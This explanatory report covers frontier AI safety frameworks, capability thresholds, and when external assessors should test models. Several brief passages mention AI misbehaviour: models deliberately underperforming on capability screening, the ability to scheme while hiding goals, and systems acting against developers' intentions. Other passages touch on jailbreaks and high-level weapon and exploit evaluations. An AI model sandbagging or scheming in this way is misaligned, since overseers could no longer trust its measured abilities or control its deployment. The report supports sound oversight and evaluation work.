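# Enabling Capability Thresholds and the Timing of External Assessment for Frontier AI Models

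## What is an enabling capability threshold?

An enabling capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could make extreme harm possible if its developer released it without extra safeguards. A model that could guide a science undergraduate through building a biological weapon would be past such a threshold. The idea is part of frontier safety frameworks, which are policies in which the companies building the most capable ("frontier") models name dangerous abilities in advance, commit to testing for them, and state what they will do if a model has one.

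The clearest definition is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its reports are therefore good evidence of what the leading developers do and how they use terms, but weaker evidence of whether their practice is adequate.

### Two thresholds in sequence

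The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that developers apply in order. A model meets the enabling capability threshold if it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm without safeguards. The acceptable deployment threshold is for deciding whether the developer may release the model or continue training it, given the filters, access limits and security around it. This second threshold is also called the residual risk threshold because it deals with the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

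Crossing an enabling capability threshold does not mean that harm will follow. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical risk analysis, treats the enabling capability as one of three elements of a risk, along with the source of the threat and the environment in which the model operates. Harm also requires someone who wants to cause it and can access the capability. Safeguards mostly work by blocking such people's access, and they leave the capability in the model. A model that has crossed the threshold therefore remains past it even with excellent filters, which affect only whether the developer may deploy it.

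Together the two thresholds form what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "if-then" structure, in which stricter safety and security measures follow if a model reaches the capability. This way, nobody has to settle today how dangerous future models will be. Developers avoid putting heavy safeguards on models that do not need them, and they have a plan ready for when one does.

The acceptable deployment threshold is the harder of the two to define, because "acceptable" needs a point of comparison. A developer can fix the comparison at a date, such as 2023. That is consistent, but it puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful. Or the developer can ask only how much risk its model adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this invites "risk creep", in which a series of models may each add too little risk to fail the test but together add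 a lot. One reckless release also changes the comparison for every developer. OpenAI's compromise is to let itself adjust its safeguards when a competitor has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

### One example from test to decision

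The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a two-stage process. Developers first assess a model's capabilities. If the model crosses a threshold, they then apply safeguards, assess how well those work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Before anyone can test for this, specialists have to work out how such a person would proceed and where they would get stuck. This is called threat modeling. Suppose they conclude that novices would get stuck on the laboratory work, because they can find the instructions but cannot carry out the procedures or fix them when they fail.

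The capability assessment then focuses on that bottleneck. The developer's staff might ask the model about laboratory protocols and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. An outside expert can help even at this point by checking whether the questions address the real obstacle or only test general knowledge of microbiology.

If the model does well and the developer concludes that it could significantly help a novice, the model has crossed the threshold. That conclusion is a judgment because "significantly" has no numerical definition, and two competent teams could reach different conclusions from the same results.

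Anthropic lists three safeguards for this threshold. The first is classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users who have legitimate reasons to ask. The second is continual attempts to defeat those classifiers, by Anthropic's own testers and by outsiders who earn bounties. The third is security controls on the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any filters.

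The developer must then determine whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic recommends an industry-wide standard that requires a strong argument that using the product or stealing the model's weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. The argument has to cover jailbreaks, which are tricks users find for getting around a model's restrictions. Outside testers can help by trying to break the safeguards, and reviewers can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

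The last step is the decision on deployment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what follows for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve it. The outcome can also be a limited release. In September 2026 Google kept its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public for the time being and restricted who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

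### What the developers call it

Hardly any company uses the Forum's term in its own framework. The table lists each member's term for the threshold and a biological example from that member. It draws on the Forum's report and on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organization that also tests models.

| Developer | Name for the threshold | Biological or chemical example | Compared with |
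|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | The world of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Capability Threshold ("High" and "Critical") | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Critical Capability Level | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
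| Microsoft | Capability Threshold (low to critical) | High: meaningful help for a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or for an expert with a novel one | Tools available now, including downloadable models |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Guiding malicious actors in developing weapons | Public research and existing tools |
| Meta | Enabling capabilities within a threat scenario | Small, low- or moderate-skill groups succeeding at complex laboratory work | What existing tools, including other frontier models, already allow |

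The names are nearly interchangeable, but the baselines in the last column matter more. A new model might give a novice exactly as much help as one that anybody can already download. That help may well count as meaningful compared with the tools of 2021, but it adds nothing to what is available now. The same model could therefore be above one company's threshold and below another's, even if both companies agree about what it can do.

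Meta also starts differently, by describing the outcomes it wants to prevent and the scenarios that could produce them. It then asks which abilities are essential to a scenario. The Frontier Model Forum cites Meta's example of such an ability, "PhD level proficiency in biology". Meta's risk levels also depend on how it plans to release the model, so the two thresholds are closer together in its framework than in the others.

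Companies also differ in which activities must wait for safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires robust safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High level. At its Critical level, which covers abilities that could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, it also requires them during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires deployment safeguards against misuse to achieve an acceptable result before external release, but not before internal use or further development. It has separate requirements for securing the weights.

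Google has also added markers below its main thresholds. Tracked Capability Levels cover harm that is significant but not severe. Alert thresholds indicate that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next scheduled assessment, which defines "approaching a threshold" more precisely than most frameworks do.

### Which risks qualify

Developers do not set thresholds of this kind for everything that can go wrong with AI. The Frontier Model Forum gives four features that put a risk in scope:

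- The model adds to the danger, and is more than an equally good substitute for a search engine or another existing tool.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, with many victims or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if an unlikely one.
- The harm could arrive too fast for a response, or be irreversible.

Three domains usually meet the criteria: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure; and advanced autonomous behavior. By February 2026, every Frontier Model Forum member's framework covered the first two, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Advanced autonomous behavior includes systems that act against their developers' intentions and systems that automate AI research so thoroughly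 that progress outpaces oversight.

The autonomy domain fits the four features least well. Analysts can study the history of weapons and cyberattacks, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that autonomous behavior has no precedents and no established methods of assessment. The companies disagree about borderline domains. Google includes large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and into the company's other policies.

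### Why ability and not computing power

A simpler trigger would be the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can measure it easily, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Legislators have found it useful for deciding which models a law covers. But it is a rough proxy for danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation than people once expected, so a fixed figure misses some small models that matter and includes large ones that are harmless. The Forum would use computation only as a first filter. A developer could instead set a limit on risk itself, as aviation regulators do with the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but frontier AI lacks the accident data that supports such a figure in aviation. Capability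 thresholds are a compromise, since they are more closely tied to harm than computation is and easier to measure than risk. But they leave out how people will use the model, so the acceptable deployment threshold has to account for that.

### How the frameworks spread

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, all with capability thresholds except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the frameworks then became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

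The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed more than the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from a stricter set that it recommends to the industry but does not promise to follow alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but the change weakens what the company commits to do when a model crosses a threshold.

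In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also begun revising its framework, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach that level.

### Who the outside assessors are

Developers run most of this process themselves. In an external assessment, also called a third-party assessment, people outside the company examine the model, its safeguards or the reasoning behind a decision. Some work for private organizations that specialize in evaluating AI. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Others work for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Government assessors matter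 most when a test requires classified knowledge that the company doesn't have. Developers also bring in individual specialists, such as biologists or cybersecurity experts.

External assessors may check the developer's own tests, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum regards external assessment as a complement to internal work, not a replacement for it, and acknowledges that few organizations can yet do it rigorously and securely. It considers assessors' help particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached an enabling capability threshold.

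## Why would outside scrutiny be worth most near a threshold?

In its August 2025 report on external assessment, the Frontier Model Forum calls such assessment "particularly valuable" when a model is approaching or has reached a threshold, and when a developer introduces a novel kind of safeguard. The Forum adds that outsiders "may be particularly helpful" with tests in highly specialized or classified fields.

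The Forum also expects scrutiny to deepen as a model approaches a threshold. For a model far from any threshold, it thinks "targeted confirmation" may be enough, meaning that outsiders check whether the developer ran its tests properly and drew sound conclusions. A model near or past a threshold might also benefit from outsiders testing it with their own methods.

The wording is cautious and commits no company to anything. It still appears to be the Frontier Model Forum's position, since the Forum's *Publications* page listed no newer technical report on the subject in September 2026. The Forum gives little argument for the claim, so most of the case has to be inferred. The closest it comes is a passage on replication, where it notes that assessors usually repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. Its example is a developer whose model falls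 just short of a dangerous level in autonomous AI research.

### Reasons to look hardest near the line

Near a threshold, a small measurement error can change the decision. Suppose a developer scores models from 0 to 100, requires safeguards at 60, and can be wrong by five points in either direction. Scores of 20 and 95 lead to the same decisions whatever the error, but a model that scores 58 could truly be on either side of the threshold. A score can be wrong because, for example, the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. The threshold itself is also unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's report on cyber risks lists as an open question how much evidence it takes to establish that a model has crossed one. This uncertainty widens the range of scores for which an outside assessment could change the decision.

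A developer whose model crosses the threshold also has to add safeguards and may have to delay a release or pause training. Below the threshold, a higher score triggers none of this and may help the company sell the product. At the threshold, one more point triggers all of it, so the company has the most reason there to find that its model has not crossed. This incentive can affect the result without anyone lying, because staff decide whether an ambiguous answer counts as a success, whether another round of elicitation is worthwhile, and whether a result is "significant". If they tend to decide in the company's favor, the company will conclude that the model is below the threshold.

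Outside assessors may also find weaknesses in a developer's safeguards that the people who built them missed. A developer has little need for safeguards while its models are harmless, so it first depends on them soon after a model crosses the threshold, when it knows least about how they fail.

The argument about specialized fields doesn't depend on how close a model is to a threshold. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quoted an official of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, who called its expertise "uniquely situated" for such testing. Anthropic later worked with the agency on a classifier for nuclear questions. Because the NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, they tested the classifier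 on hundreds of artificial prompts that Anthropic generated from the agency's examples. Without that help, a company might not know which answers are dangerous, and so could not tell how close its model is to a nuclear threshold.

### What a second test is worth

A medical test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarizes a model that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer built on this idea, with two cut-off points for the probability of disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower cut-off, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only when the probability falls between them.

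The same calculation works for a model that may have crossed a threshold, here with illustrative numbers. Let p be the probability, after the developer's internal tests, that the model has crossed. Failing to add safeguards to a model that has crossed causes a loss of 100 units, and adding them to one that has not causes a loss of 10. An outside test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model has crossed.

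Without the outside test, the developer can leave the safeguards off, for an expected loss of 100p, or add them, for an expected loss of 10(1 − p). It chooses whichever is smaller. With the test, it adds safeguards if the result is positive and leaves them off if it is negative. It can still go wrong, because the test may miss a crossing (with probability 0.1p, at a cost of 100) or raise a false alarm (with probability 0.1(1 − p), at a cost of 10). The expected loss is therefore

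0.1p × 100 + 0.1(1 − p) × 10 = 1 + 9p.

The value of the test is how much it reduces the expected loss. If acting on the result would increase that loss, the developer can ignore the test, and its value is zero.

| Chance of a crossing (p) | Best choice without the test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss acting on the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No safeguards | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0 |
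| 5% | No safeguards | 5.00 | 1.45 | 3.55 |
| 9.1% | Either | 9.09 | 1.82 | 7.27 |
| 30% | Safeguards | 7.00 | 3.70 | 3.30 |
| 50% | Safeguards | 5.00 | 5.50 | 0 |

The test has value only when p is between about 1.1% and 47%, because outside that range no result would change the decision. If p is 1%, a positive result raises the chance of a crossing to about 8%, which is still too low to justify safeguards. If p is 50%, a negative result lowers it to 10%, and safeguards are still needed.

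Outside scrutiny is worth most when the probability of a crossing is one in eleven, or about 9%, because the developer then has no reason to prefer either adding the safeguard or leaving it out. This is far below an even chance because missing a crossing is ten times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard. Doctors reason the same way about lethal diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, whereas they want to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy.

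The worse the harm from a missed crossing, the earlier an outside test is most valuable. If a missed crossing does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the test is worth most when p is about 1%, and worth nothing once p is above roughly 8%. Enabling capability thresholds concern extreme harm, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. In that case, an outside capability test is of little use if the developer waits until its model has probably crossed the threshold. "Approaching" would have to mean that the model is unlikely to have crossed, but that the chance is no longer negligible.

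Once a crossing is likely, the developer should add safeguards anyway, and it needs to know whether they work. The example has so far assumed that they always do, but suppose there is a one-in-five chance that they fail completely. If p is 50%, the expected loss from failure is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, twice the 5 units the developer expects to waste on safeguards it might not need. Outsiders who find the flaw in time for a repair can prevent much of that loss, while another capability test of the same quality saves nothing. The Forum's phrase "approaching, or have reached" therefore covers two jobs, measuring the model beforehand and attacking its safeguards afterwards.

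In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that third parties had invested little in assessing whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat. They considered this gap increasingly important as models approach or cross dangerous thresholds.

### What the example takes for granted

The range in which a test is useful depends on how good the test is. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how both the doctor's cut-off points follow from the costs of the two mistakes and the accuracy of the test. If the outside test in the example were right 80% of the time instead of 90%, it would be useful only between about 2.4% and 29%, and its peak value would fall from 7.3 to 5.5. If the 90% test cost 2 units to carry out, its range would shrink to between 3.3% and 37%.

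More importantly, the 90% has to be accuracy beyond what the internal tests have already shown. Outsiders who ask the same questions in the same way will probably repeat the developer's mistakes, so their agreement proves little. Rerunning a test can uncover a scoring error but can't show that the test measured the wrong thing. This supports the Forum's view that models near a threshold need independent methods as well as confirmation.

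The developer must also be able and willing to act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) states that evaluation has value only through a repair that depends on it. The firm it studied received evaluation findings every two weeks for five months but changed its production system only three times. The firm may have bundled many fixes into a few releases, but more frequent findings would probably still have helped it little. An AI company that has already committed to a release date would be in a similar position, since even an excellent assessment would come too late to affect the release.

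### Whose losses count

In the example so far, every loss counts equally, whoever suffers it. In practice, the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, while the company would pay for the safeguards and lose the sales.

Suppose the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, or 10 units out of 100. Safeguards are then worthwhile for the developer only if p is above 50%, although they are worthwhile for society as a whole above 9%. The developer's expected loss is 1 unit if it acts on the outside test, whatever p is, and 10p if it leaves the safeguards off, so it gains from the test only if p is above 10%. At 9%, where the test is worth most to society, the developer would prefer not to have it.

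The developer's share of the harm may be more than a tenth, since legal liability, reputation and the fears of its own staff all give it more to lose from a catastrophe. But as long as it bears only part of the harm it causes, it will want too little testing, and the shortfall is worst when p is low and the harm is large.

Pollution control provides good field evidence on such incentives. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat over two years. The state required these plants to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. In the plants that kept this system, 29% of audits falsely reported emissions as within the legal limit. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for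 particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%.

Many of the false readings were just below the limit. This fits the incentive argument well, because such a reading saved the plant from penalties, and a much lower one would have gained it nothing more. A regulator looking for false reports could have started with the readings just below the limit. The comparison with AI companies is imperfect, because the Gujarat plant's limit was a number set by law, and a second visit with the right instruments could settle what it was emitting.

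The study also shows that using outsiders is not enough, since the people who filed the false reports were outsiders. The plants chose and paid them, sometimes less than it would have cost to take the measurements. AI assessors face a milder form of the same pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors depend on good relations with developers for access to future models, which may discourage them from publishing awkward findings. If the outside assessor in the example missed half of all crossings instead of a tenth, the peak value of the test would drop from 7.3 to 3.6. This pressure is also likely to be strongest near a threshold, because the developer cares most about the result there.

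### The developer's own estimate

Using closeness to a threshold to trigger outside scrutiny is circular, because the developer's own tests determine how close the model appears to be, and those tests are what outsiders are supposed to check.

Suppose the true chance of a crossing, given everything a competent tester could have found out, is 9%, but the developer puts it at 1%. At 1%, the rule does not call for an outside test, so the developer releases the model without one and without safeguards. The expected loss is 9 units, whereas with the test it would have been 1.81. The test would have been worth nearly as much as an outside test can ever be.

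A developer acting in good faith but without specialized knowledge may ask questions that are too easy or miss the step that matters, and mistakenly conclude that its model is far from the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that outside reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design. That advice is hard to reconcile with delaying outside review until the same tests show that a threshold is near.

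A model's abilities can also increase suddenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 10% for how often it tests. The developer had committed to assessing a new frontier model before its first external release and again when it found "meaningful new capabilities". The reviewers recommended testing at regular intervals instead of waiting to notice a jump, because by then the jump may be too large for the safeguards the developer has prepared.

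The remaining possibility is that the estimate is self-serving. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s as "costly state verification". *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models an investor who finances a firm whose profits only the firm can see. The investor can verify those profits only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the firm will pay the smallest amount the contract allows, so the best contract sets a fixed payment, and the investor audits only if the firm says it cannot pay in full. The arrangement resembles an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy proceedings for borrowers who default.

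Outsiders should check an AI developer's claim that a model is below the threshold, because that claim saves the developer money. A company that announces that a model has crossed the threshold takes on expensive obligations and has little reason to say so falsely, so outsiders can usually take its word and spend their time on the safeguards.

This partly supports the Forum, since a developer can save money by claiming that its model is just below the threshold. But claiming that it is far below saves just as much. If outsiders examine only the models reported to be just below, a developer that wants to avoid examination has a reason to report a larger margin. In Gujarat, false readings bunched just under the limit, where readings attracted little scrutiny. They might well have moved lower if the regulator had started to check readings in that range.

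Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) reaches a result that is even less convenient for the Forum. In its model, a tax collector decides how often to audit people based on the wealth they report. The most efficient policy is to audit people who report the least wealth most often and never audit those who report the most. Kattwinkel and Preusser's *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025) reproduces the main insights by a different method. Applied literally to AI, the result would mean that assessors start with the models reported to be weakest.

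That would be a mistake, because in the tax model each extra unit of reported wealth raises the tax, whereas a developer's costs jump at the threshold and are much the same everywhere below it. There is also independent evidence about most models. A small, old model's poor results on general benchmarks are public, so nobody needs to pay an assessor to confirm that it cannot design a weapon. Menichini and Simmons extended the verification model to include an outside signal of this kind and found that audits should target particular combinations of signal and report. For AI, auditors would look for a model that leads the field on public tests of biology or programming but that its developer describes as far below the corresponding threshold.

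Outsiders can examine a claim of this kind in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's written argument that its model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, that is, to pursue its own goals while hiding them from its developers. The company had cited the argument in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stated that the model had not reached an alert threshold. The reviewers could not tell from the company's documents whether the argument had influenced the decision to release the model or was only research. This matters a good deal because outsiders assessing a claim that a model is below a threshold need to know what depends on that claim.

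### Checking some models regardless

The obvious reply to the circularity objection is to give every frontier model some outside scrutiny, whatever its developer believes about it. In the worked example, a test at p = 1% was worth nothing only because the 1% estimate was correct. A modest check on how the developer reached that estimate can be worthwhile even when a full capability test is not.

Townsend showed that auditing a random share of suspicious reports can be better than auditing all of them, because it saves money while still discouraging lies. Suppose a developer saves 10 units by falsely claiming to be below a threshold, and outsiders check one claim in five. The developer gains nothing on average from lying if it would lose at least 50 units when caught.

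Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on half of the plants in their experiment. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent independent technicians to repeat a random 20% of the readings without notice. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The effect held for the same auditors working under both systems, so it was not due to recruiting more honest people. But the experiment tested all four changes together, so its results don't isolate the effect of the random checks.

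Random checks would be harder to arrange for AI because someone has to be able to insist on them. Border and Sobel assume that the auditor can commit to a policy in advance. They point out that this is difficult because, if the policy makes everybody honest, each audit only confirms what the auditor expected, and the auditor is tempted to skip it and save the money. A surprise inspection also does little to deter a company that can refuse it, and Brundage and colleagues found at the start of 2026 that developers took part in outside evaluations voluntarily and had a lot of influence over the terms.

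Disagreement about the results is a deeper problem. In the models of Townsend and of Border and Sobel, audits always reveal the truth. In *Disputes, Debt and Equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2014), the firm and its lender may disagree about what the firm earned, and the best contracts then limit penalties and avoid random monitoring. A company can easily dispute a finding that its model would "significantly" help a novice, so a heavy penalty based on that finding after a rare check would be hard to defend. This suggests using random checks mainly for narrower questions with clearer answers, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described, ran them on the model it later released, and reported all the results.

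Capacity is also limited. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) analyzes an auditor who can check only some of the people making claims, and finds that the best scheme aims random audits at selected claims. A similar compromise would be reasonable for AI. Assessors could concentrate on models that look capable from the outside and choose at random among the rest.

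Along these lines, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) recommends a basic level of assurance for frontier AI in general, roughly equal to the best current practice, and soon a higher level for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the higher level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Whether a company needs the higher level depends on how it compares with its competitors on general benchmarks, not on its own estimate of p. Outsiders can make that comparison themselves once a model is public.

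Such a trigger can also be wrong, either by requiring an audit of a harmless model or by missing a specialized one that performs poorly on general benchmarks but is dangerous in one field, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest adding separate triggers for particular risks, which would reintroduce capability thresholds. A developer's report that a model is near a threshold would then be one of several reasons for closer scrutiny, and a report that it is far from one would not be enough to avoid scrutiny altogether.

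## How do developers measure how close a model is?

Developers judge how close a model is to a threshold by running a series of tests that become slower, more expensive and more realistic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three stages. In a relative assessment, the developer compares the new model with older models it has already cleared. In a bottleneck assessment, it tests the model on the steps that experts think keep most people from causing severe harm. In a threat simulation, people or the model itself work through a harmless version of a large part of an attack.

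A model cleared at an early stage doesn't need the later ones. Comparing benchmark scores takes days, while a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks. Threat simulations cost so much that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running some of them periodically to gauge the danger from current AI in general, rather than for every model. In practice, developers often run the stages in parallel or out of order.

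### Screening against older models

Screening can start before training ends. Some developers exempt any model trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless it specializes in something sensitive such as biological sequences. They screen the rest by watching early signs of ability, including benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. An unusual jump in measured ability leads to closer testing. An unexpectedly low result may too, because the test could be faulty or the model could be deliberately underperforming.

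Once the model is ready, the developer runs standard benchmarks. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum names LAB-Bench, which tests practical research tasks, and WMDP, which tests knowledge that might interest a weapon-maker. For cyber, developers typically use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. At this stage, the developer looks for a score above that of an older model, rather than a fixed score that signals danger. If the new model scores consistently lower than one that was safe without safeguards, the developer can stop testing.

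In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared the model with its larger ones and judged that it did not advance the frontier they had set. Anthropic may skip the most laborious tests for such models, such as trials with human participants.

Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into a single index. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released that September, reports an index score of 162.0 (95% confidence interval 158.2 to 169.0). The previous leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1), and the two intervals mostly overlap. An index like this can show that a model belongs to the leading group, but not which model in that group is ahead, let alone which is closer to building a weapon.

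General benchmarks can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that can interpret what is happening on a laboratory bench might help a novice more than one that can't but has higher general scores. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that specialists consider what new abilities would mean for an attacker, whatever the benchmarks show.

### Ruling a model out

If comparison can't rule out a dangerous ability in a model, the developer can try a rule-out test, which is easy enough that any model with the ability should pass it. Failing the test shows that the model lacks the ability, but a model that passes may lack it too.

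Failing a capability test can be much stronger evidence than passing one. In an example with invented figures, a model has a 10% chance of being past a threshold, and it takes a test that dangerous models pass 98% of the time and harmless models pass 60% of the time. Failing lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%, while passing raises it only to about 15%.

The Virology Capabilities Test, by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, compares models with human experts on multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the human expert average of 0.221. A model well below that level probably can't give a novice an expert's knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this approach depends on the assumption that people with clearly less than expert ability do not pose an unacceptable risk.

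Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. At more than twice the expert average, the test can no longer rule out anything for a leading model.

Capture-the-flag exercises can serve the same purpose in cybersecurity if they are hard enough. Meta's framework lists reliably completing complex exercises at a professional level as one of the abilities needed for a fully automated attack on a well-protected company. A model that can't do this is below Meta's threshold for that scenario, but the framework doesn't specify what success rate counts as reliable.

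Some tests can still rule out a capability. Anthropic's CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date, and has it diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that it could not replace them.

A developer's inability to rule out that a model has reached a threshold can have consequences, even without proof that the model has reached it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert opinion, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. This is a weaker claim than saying a model has those capabilities, and a developer can reach it much sooner.

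### Testing the hardest steps at full strength

The tests that follow are meant to measure what a determined attacker could get from the model, which may be far more than ordinary users see. Testers give the model tools, let it reason for longer, and try different prompts. They often use a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the testing effort to the attacker. A well-funded group might retrain a stolen model to remove its restrictions, while an amateur would probably rely on jailbreaks found online.

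For known biological weapons, Anthropic uses two long virology tasks that it developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The model has to design the entire complex process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other.

For novel weapons, one of the hard steps is designing biological sequences that do something new. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given a test of this skill to 57 people from the top of the American job market since 2018. Test-takers get a set of RNA sequences with scores for an unnamed property, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones to score as high as possible. People have two to three hours. Each model gets eight attempts, each with two hours of computer time and a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process).

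Anthropic's two alarm levels for this test are an average score above the 75th percentile of the human participants and an average score above the best participant's. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the lower level on both prediction and design. The company describes the test as "necessary but insufficient", because designing a sequence is only an early part of making a weapon.

In cybersecurity, one hard step is turning a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench tests this with 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 turns to build an attack. Software checks for 16 signs of progress, in five tiers that range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker wants. Anthropic gives the model five attempts at each flaw under each of two conditions. In one condition, the testing software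 prompts the model to keep trying if it stops early, a simple form of elicitation.

Without that encouragement, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 of the 16 signs. It takes judgment to decide how alarming this is, because Anthropic defines its higher cyber tier in words, as the ability to conduct operations completely autonomously, develop novel attacks and adapt to stay inside a target. ExploitBench measures part of that ability, and the model starts with the flaw already identified, whereas a real attacker may have to find one.

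### Trials with people

A model may do well on isolated tasks and still be little help to someone attempting a whole project. The usual way to measure how much it helps is an uplift trial, in which some participants work with the model, others work without it, and researchers compare the results.

Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the results, describes the participants as biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. In the virology trial, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 2* of the summary reports average scores ranging from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the most capable setup.

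The second score is two and a half times the first, which is a large effect. But there is no agreed ratio at which uplift becomes "significant", and the trial tested trained biologists, whereas the lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds covers people with only a basic technical background. In the other trial, a clearer danger sign would have been a plan for a catastrophe that graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out, but no participant produced one.

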